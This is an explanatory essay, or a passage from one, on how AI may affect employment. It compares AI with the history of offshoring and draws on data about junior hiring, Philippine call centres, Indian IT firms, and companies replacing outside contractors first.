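Junior jobs used to combine routine work with an apprenticeship. In 2019 the consulting firm Deloitte trained nearly 10,000 graduates, who were not yet worth much to clients but would supply its future managers. Remote work made the apprenticeship harder to provide and made it easier to hire people trained elsewhere. Fewer than 4% of workers lived more than 50 miles from their workplace in 2019, while more than 12% of new hires do now. Then AI became a cheap substitute for the routine work that had offset the cost of training beginners.

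Deming suggests looking for AI's effects from May 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. He thinks ChatGPT's release is the wrong starting date. Only 5.4% of US firms had adopted AI by early 2024.

Deming argues that remote work made office tasks easier for software to handle because it produced written records, and he compares remote work to the shipping container and AI to the crane. He also draws on a model by Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, in which costly training and AI that does junior work reinforce each other. When a firm struggles to train beginners, it has more reason to automate their tasks, which in turn reduces what it gains from training.

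If AI and remote work reinforce each other, junior hiring should have fallen in jobs with a lot of both by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Lambert and Schindler included a term for this combined effect and found no sign of it. In the data by firm, the extra effect on the junior share was almost exactly zero. In the data by state and occupation, jobs that ranked high on both measures had a smaller fall than the separate effects implied. But their data stop in 2025, so they can't rule out that the second half of Deming's sequence has only just begun.

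Deming is also sceptical that AI will keep affecting mainly the young. That would require AI to be good enough to do a junior's work but never a manager's. If AI continues to improve, he expects it to affect more senior workers too.

Firms that bring their staff back to the office can help test these explanations. If the main obstacle to hiring beginners was the difficulty of supervising them remotely, those firms should start hiring them again, as the company that Emanuel and her co-authors studied did after its offices reopened. If AI has since taken over beginners' routine work, junior hiring should recover much less at a firm that returns to the office in 2027 than at one that returned in 2022.

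## Whether the offshoring record carries over to AI

In the 2000s, economists estimated that a quarter or more of American jobs could move abroad, and most of those jobs stayed. Anyone who doubts that AI will cause mass job losses can point to that record. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Offshorability scores measured how much work could move, not how much would.
2. Little of that potential turned into net job losses in the US.
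3. AI exposure scores also measure what is technically possible.
4. Therefore, little of that potential will turn into net job losses either.

The first premise is right, since Blinder made no estimate of how many jobs would actually move.

Ozimek found that total employment in the most offshorable occupations grew about as fast as in the least offshorable ones. But some people who had to change jobs lost a lot of income, so the offshoring record is less comforting for individual workers than for the economy.

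The third premise is the weakest. Most exposure scores measure whether AI could save time on a task, so they may overstate how much work it could take over. They may also understate it, because they describe the AI of a particular year, and ratings of what chatbots could do in 2023 soon went out of date. Blinder, by contrast, could reasonably assume steady progress in communications technology.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if the obstacles that kept work in the US also protect people from AI. Some do, but several of the most important don't.

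### Which obstacles AI shares with offshoring

Language and time zones limit AI much less than they limit offshoring. Baldwin and Dingel suggest that French speakers in Quebec are in effect farther from a New York employer than English speakers in Calgary, although Calgary is thousands of kilometres farther away. A language model can answer in either language at any hour.

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge whether existing technology could feasibly take over a meaningful share of the labour in each of 18,797 tasks, separately for each of 124 economies. The model's explanations suggest that tasks are harder to automate when they depend on local knowledge and trusted relationships, and easier when firms have digital records and connected systems. Such relationships also helped to keep work from going abroad.

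The supply of trained workers limited offshoring but hardly limits AI. A bank that wanted 500 more people in Manila had to find, hire and train them, and so did its competitors. Once an AI agent can handle a certain kind of call, the bank can run 500 copies of it if it can get the computing capacity.

AI can also save more money than offshoring. The IMF working paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025) cites an estimate that offshoring cut companies' costs by 20–40%, even after the expense of setting up abroad. For example, a customer's query might cost $10 to answer in the US and $7 in Manila. If an AI system handled each query for $1 but passed one in five to a person in Manila, the average cost would be $1 + 0.2 × $7, or $2.40.

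That saving depends on the AI recognising which queries it can't answer. If it also gets one query in 20 wrong without anyone noticing, and each mistake costs the company $100 in refunds and lost customers, the average cost per query rises by $5, to $7.40. Unless people make such mistakes too, the company would do better to keep paying them. The need to check work therefore limits AI as well as offshoring, and probably limits AI more. A contractor in Manila can sign a contract, pay a penalty and retrain a careless employee, but someone else has to take responsibility for an AI agent's mistakes.

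The need for coordination also limits both offshoring and AI automation. A manager has to explain the work to an AI agent much as they would to an unfamiliar worker abroad, and agents still do badly when nobody has told them what matters.

Some laws that limit offshoring also limit automation. A licensing rule that stops a doctor abroad from reading American scans can also stop software from reading them alone. But some political resistance applies only to offshoring. According to HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, two bills in the US Congress would require employers to give notice before moving call centre work abroad, and would publicly list those that move it and bar them from federal grants and contracts. Both bills were still in committee in mid-2026. Penalties for moving work abroad could encourage automation, because a company deterred from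 sending its calls to Manila might use software to answer them instead of hiring Americans.

Offshoring also developed more slowly than AI has. Distance reduced trade in services almost as much in 2019 as in 2005, whereas the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Employers had a long time to get used to offshoring, and workers had time to retrain or retire.

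The offshoring record is a good reason not to treat an exposure score as a forecast of job losses. But it doesn't suggest that AI will cause few job losses, because AI doesn't face the shortage of trained workers, the language barrier or the slow pace of change that held offshoring back.

### Work that has already moved

Whether work has actually been offshored may predict automation better than whether it could be. Before a company can hand work to a contractor abroad, it has to write down the procedures, decide how to measure the results, give outsiders access to its systems and accept that the worker will never meet the customer. An employer has to do most of the same things to use an AI agent. Two bookkeeping jobs can get the same offshorability score even if one is done in Manila from a written manual and the other depends on what a clerk in Ohio remembers about each client.

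The trade site Outsource Accelerator also argues that repetition and predictability made work easy to offshore and now put it at risk from AI. Blinder and Krueger found that repetitive jobs were no more offshorable than others, but companies may still have chosen the more predictable jobs to offshore.

A counterargument is that if a company could have automated a task cheaply in 2010, it had no reason to pay someone in Bangalore to do it. Offshored work therefore includes a lot that older software couldn't handle, such as unusual requests and conversation, but language models are good at conversation.

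Official estimates rate this work as highly exposed. Cucio and Hennig combined Felten's measure of AI exposure with the IMF's measure of complementarity and applied both to the Philippine labour force survey of October 2022. About a third of workers were in highly exposed jobs. Most of those jobs also scored high on complementarity, which left 14% of the workforce in jobs that AI seemed more likely to replace than to help. Business process outsourcing, the industry that runs call centres and back offices for foreign companies, had the highest proportion of jobs at risk. It employed only about 3% of Philippine workers, but its revenue in 2023 nearly equalled the money Filipinos abroad sent home.

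The study assumes that a job consists of the same tasks in the Philippines as in the US. Garg and colleagues show why American scores can mislead in other countries even when the tasks are identical. In low-income countries, 43% of the model's task ratings changed from exposed to not exposed when local conditions were taken into account, compared with 7% in high-income countries. This is probably less of a problem for a Manila call centre than for most Philippine workplaces, because the call centre uses its American client's systems and serves that client's customers.

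Earlier official estimates are a reason for caution. In 2017 the International Labour Organization estimated that 89% of Philippine outsourcing workers were at high risk of automation. But the industry kept growing and employed 1.7 million people by 2023, according to Cucio and Hennig. The estimate covered cloud computing and software that follows fixed rules, neither of which could talk to an angry customer. It failed as a forecast of jobs for much the same reason as offshorability scores did, but that failure is weak evidence of what newer AI will do.

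### Philippine call centres

The Philippine industry was still growing in 2026. Manila Bulletin (2026) reported that it employed 1.9 million people in 2025, up from 1.82 million a year earlier. Most of them worked in contact centres and related services, where employment rose by 4% to 1.68 million (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*). The contact centre association expected slower growth of 2.8% in 2026.

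The industry has also become much less optimistic. In July 2026 the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP, 2026) published a new outlook for 2028, and its low scenario has 50,000 fewer workers than the industry had in 2025. BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026) reported that the industry blamed AI and foreign competition.

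The figures don't look like a forecast that AI will do the same work with fewer people. Dividing revenue by the number of workers shows why:

| Year | Workers | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.90 million | $40 billion | $21,100 |
| 2026, forecast | 1.97 million | $42 billion | $21,300 |
| 2028, original target | 2.50 million | $59 billion | $23,600 |
| 2028, new high scenario | 2.14 million | $50.5 billion | $23,600 |
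| 2028, new low scenario | 1.85 million | $43.3 billion | $23,400 |

IBPAP set its original targets for jobs and revenue in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and has since cut both by almost the same proportion. It seems to expect less business than it did then, because if it expected AI to replace workers while the business stayed, it would have cut the jobs target by more than the revenue target. AI could be the reason it expects less business, if American companies automate calls themselves or demand lower prices, but so could cheaper competitors.

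The original target was also ambitious. The economist J.C. Punongbayan calculates in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) that reaching it would have required employment to grow by 9.6% a year from 2025. The new high scenario requires about 4%, close to the recent rate. Before the cut, Malaya reported that the industry planned to review its targets because of rising costs and a shortage of qualified people.

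Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, argues that revenue is becoming less tied to employment as companies automate and clients pay for results instead of hours. So far this is mostly a forecast. Revenue grew 1 percentage point faster than employment in 2023 and 0.6 points faster in 2025. The gap is projected to widen to 1.7 points in 2026.

Headcounts can also include people who have no work. Philippine employers may put staff on "floating status", which suspends them for up to six months without dismissing them. Ammachchi reports allegations that the outsourcing company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 call centre workers. Former employees said the American telecoms company Verizon had ended its contract with TTEC, but this doesn't show whether AI was involved. Other companies are still expanding. Concentrix announced a site in Quezon City that it expects to create 4,000 jobs, and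 Omega Healthcare talked of doubling its Philippine staff to 5,000 in 2026.

AI both helps and replaces call-centre workers. Guanzon (2026), in *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next*, reports from Davao City that workers use it to reply faster, correct their grammar and manage heavy workloads, but fear it will eventually take their jobs. Outsource Accelerator describes a quality analyst named Ivan, who lost his job along with more than 70 colleagues at one call centre after helping to improve the AI that replaced them.

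Employment can fall even when AI only assists workers. Punongbayan cites research that found customer support workers resolved 15% more problems an hour with AI assistance, with the least experienced gaining most. At that rate, a call centre could handle the same number of problems with 13% fewer people, and would need 15% more problems to keep everyone employed.

### Indian IT services

India's outsourcing companies do more programming and technical support, and their hiring has been much less steady. The country's top IT companies together added only 17 employees in the first nine months of the financial year that began in April 2025, according to Outsource Accelerator. Tata Consultancy Services, the largest, laid off nearly 20,000 people that year.

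Hiring then recovered somewhat. The five largest companies added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). But 16,055 is still a small addition for companies that together employ well over a million people, and the 2025 figure was low because of the TCS layoffs.

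Revenue growth has also been weak. EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) reported that revenue in the July–September quarter grew from the previous quarter by 2.3% at HCLTech, 1.2% at Infosys and 0.5% at TCS, after adjusting for exchange rates, and not at all at Wipro. TCS increased its workforce by about 0.7% in the same quarter, so it showed no sign of growing revenue without adding staff.

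AI creates work for India's IT companies as well as taking it away. EconoTimes' *TCS Reports $3.1 Billion Annualized AI Revenue, More Than 10% of Sales* (2026) reports that AI brought in just over a tenth of TCS's revenue, though companies define AI revenue differently. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, partly credits AI for the industry's steady profit margins.

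Mid-career jobs are under more pressure than the most junior ones. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that companies were laying off more people with five to 12 years' experience than they replaced. These people worked in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support, where Sharma said AI was reducing routine work. New graduates made up 60–65% of the net increase in staff at the largest companies.

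This is the opposite of the American pattern, in which the youngest workers in exposed jobs fell behind. One possible reason is that an Indian company can hire a graduate cheaply and train them for new kinds of work, while an experienced tester costs more and knows mainly how to test. If so, doing routine work may put people at more risk than being young does. But Sharma's account is one recruiter's view, and weak demand could also lead companies to cut their more expensive staff.

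Layoffs are a poor guide to changes in staffing at these companies, because so many people leave anyway. TCS had 598,056 employees in September 2026 and was losing 13.3% of its staff a year, according to *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). That is about 80,000 people a year, so TCS could repeat its 2025 cut by hiring no replacements for three months.

### What the growth shows

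The optimistic reading is that AI makes outsourced services better and cheaper, so foreign companies buy more of them. Filipinos could then move into more complex work, such as financial analysis and health care administration. Employment figures up to 2026 fit this reading and rule out the sudden collapse that some people expected after ChatGPT, but they can't show how fast the industry would have grown without AI. Punongbayan notes that companies can cut some jobs while adding others, and that the threat of American restrictions may be delaying expansion.

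The pessimistic reading is that the growth happened because old contracts were still in place and AI couldn't yet do the whole job. *Growth Potential and Structural Challenges in the Philippines* (2025), from AMRO, which monitors Asian economies, warns that AI threatens low-value outsourcing. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reported that automation was already replacing some tasks in both countries.

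The pessimists have the better case on routine work, where there are specific accounts of AI replacing testers and quality analysts. Their claim about total employment is still mostly a prediction. Three years of growth after ChatGPT's release offers limited reassurance, though, because agents that can finish much office work without help were available for only part of that time.

### Contractors before employees

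Some companies seem to be replacing contractors before their own staff. Axios' *AI is already displacing these jobs* (2025) described research from MIT's NANDA project, which found that companies were gaining from AI by replacing outsourcing firms and outside agencies rather than by cutting internal jobs. According to the news site Mezha, the same research found that some companies had saved $2–10 million by ending outsourced services. One reportedly saved $8 million a year with a tool that cost $8,000, though that cost presumably excludes the time its staff spent getting the tool to work.

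This is the most direct support for realised offshoring as a predictor, but an outside agency may be in the same country as its client, and the savings don't show how many people abroad lost work. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the continued growth in the Philippines, unless new clients replaced the ones who left.

The order in which jobs disappear also doesn't necessarily show which work AI does best. In the earlier example, replacing an American who costs $10 a query saves $7.60, while replacing someone in Manila saves $4.60. Based on these savings alone, a company should replace the American first. But it may replace the contractor in Manila first because it can let a contract expire without paying severance or facing its own employees. Realised offshoring could then predict where jobs disappear first even if AI were equally good at the work in both places.

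Companies that reversed course are easier to find among those that cut their own staff than among those that replaced contractors abroad. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia dropped a plan to cut 45 customer service jobs, weeks after saying that a voice bot had made them unnecessary. A company that regretted replacing a contractor could quietly sign a new contract, so the lack of well-known reversals abroad doesn't mean that those replacements worked.

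If AI replaces contractors first, American job figures will be slow to show it. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks in the US and pays for another 100 in Manila. AI starts doing half of the work, and the insurer ends the Manila contract but keeps all its own clerks. A test like Ozimek's, which compares scores with US employment, would find no effect, just as Ozimek's found none for offshoring. If AI then improved further, any new cuts would have to come from the US clerks.
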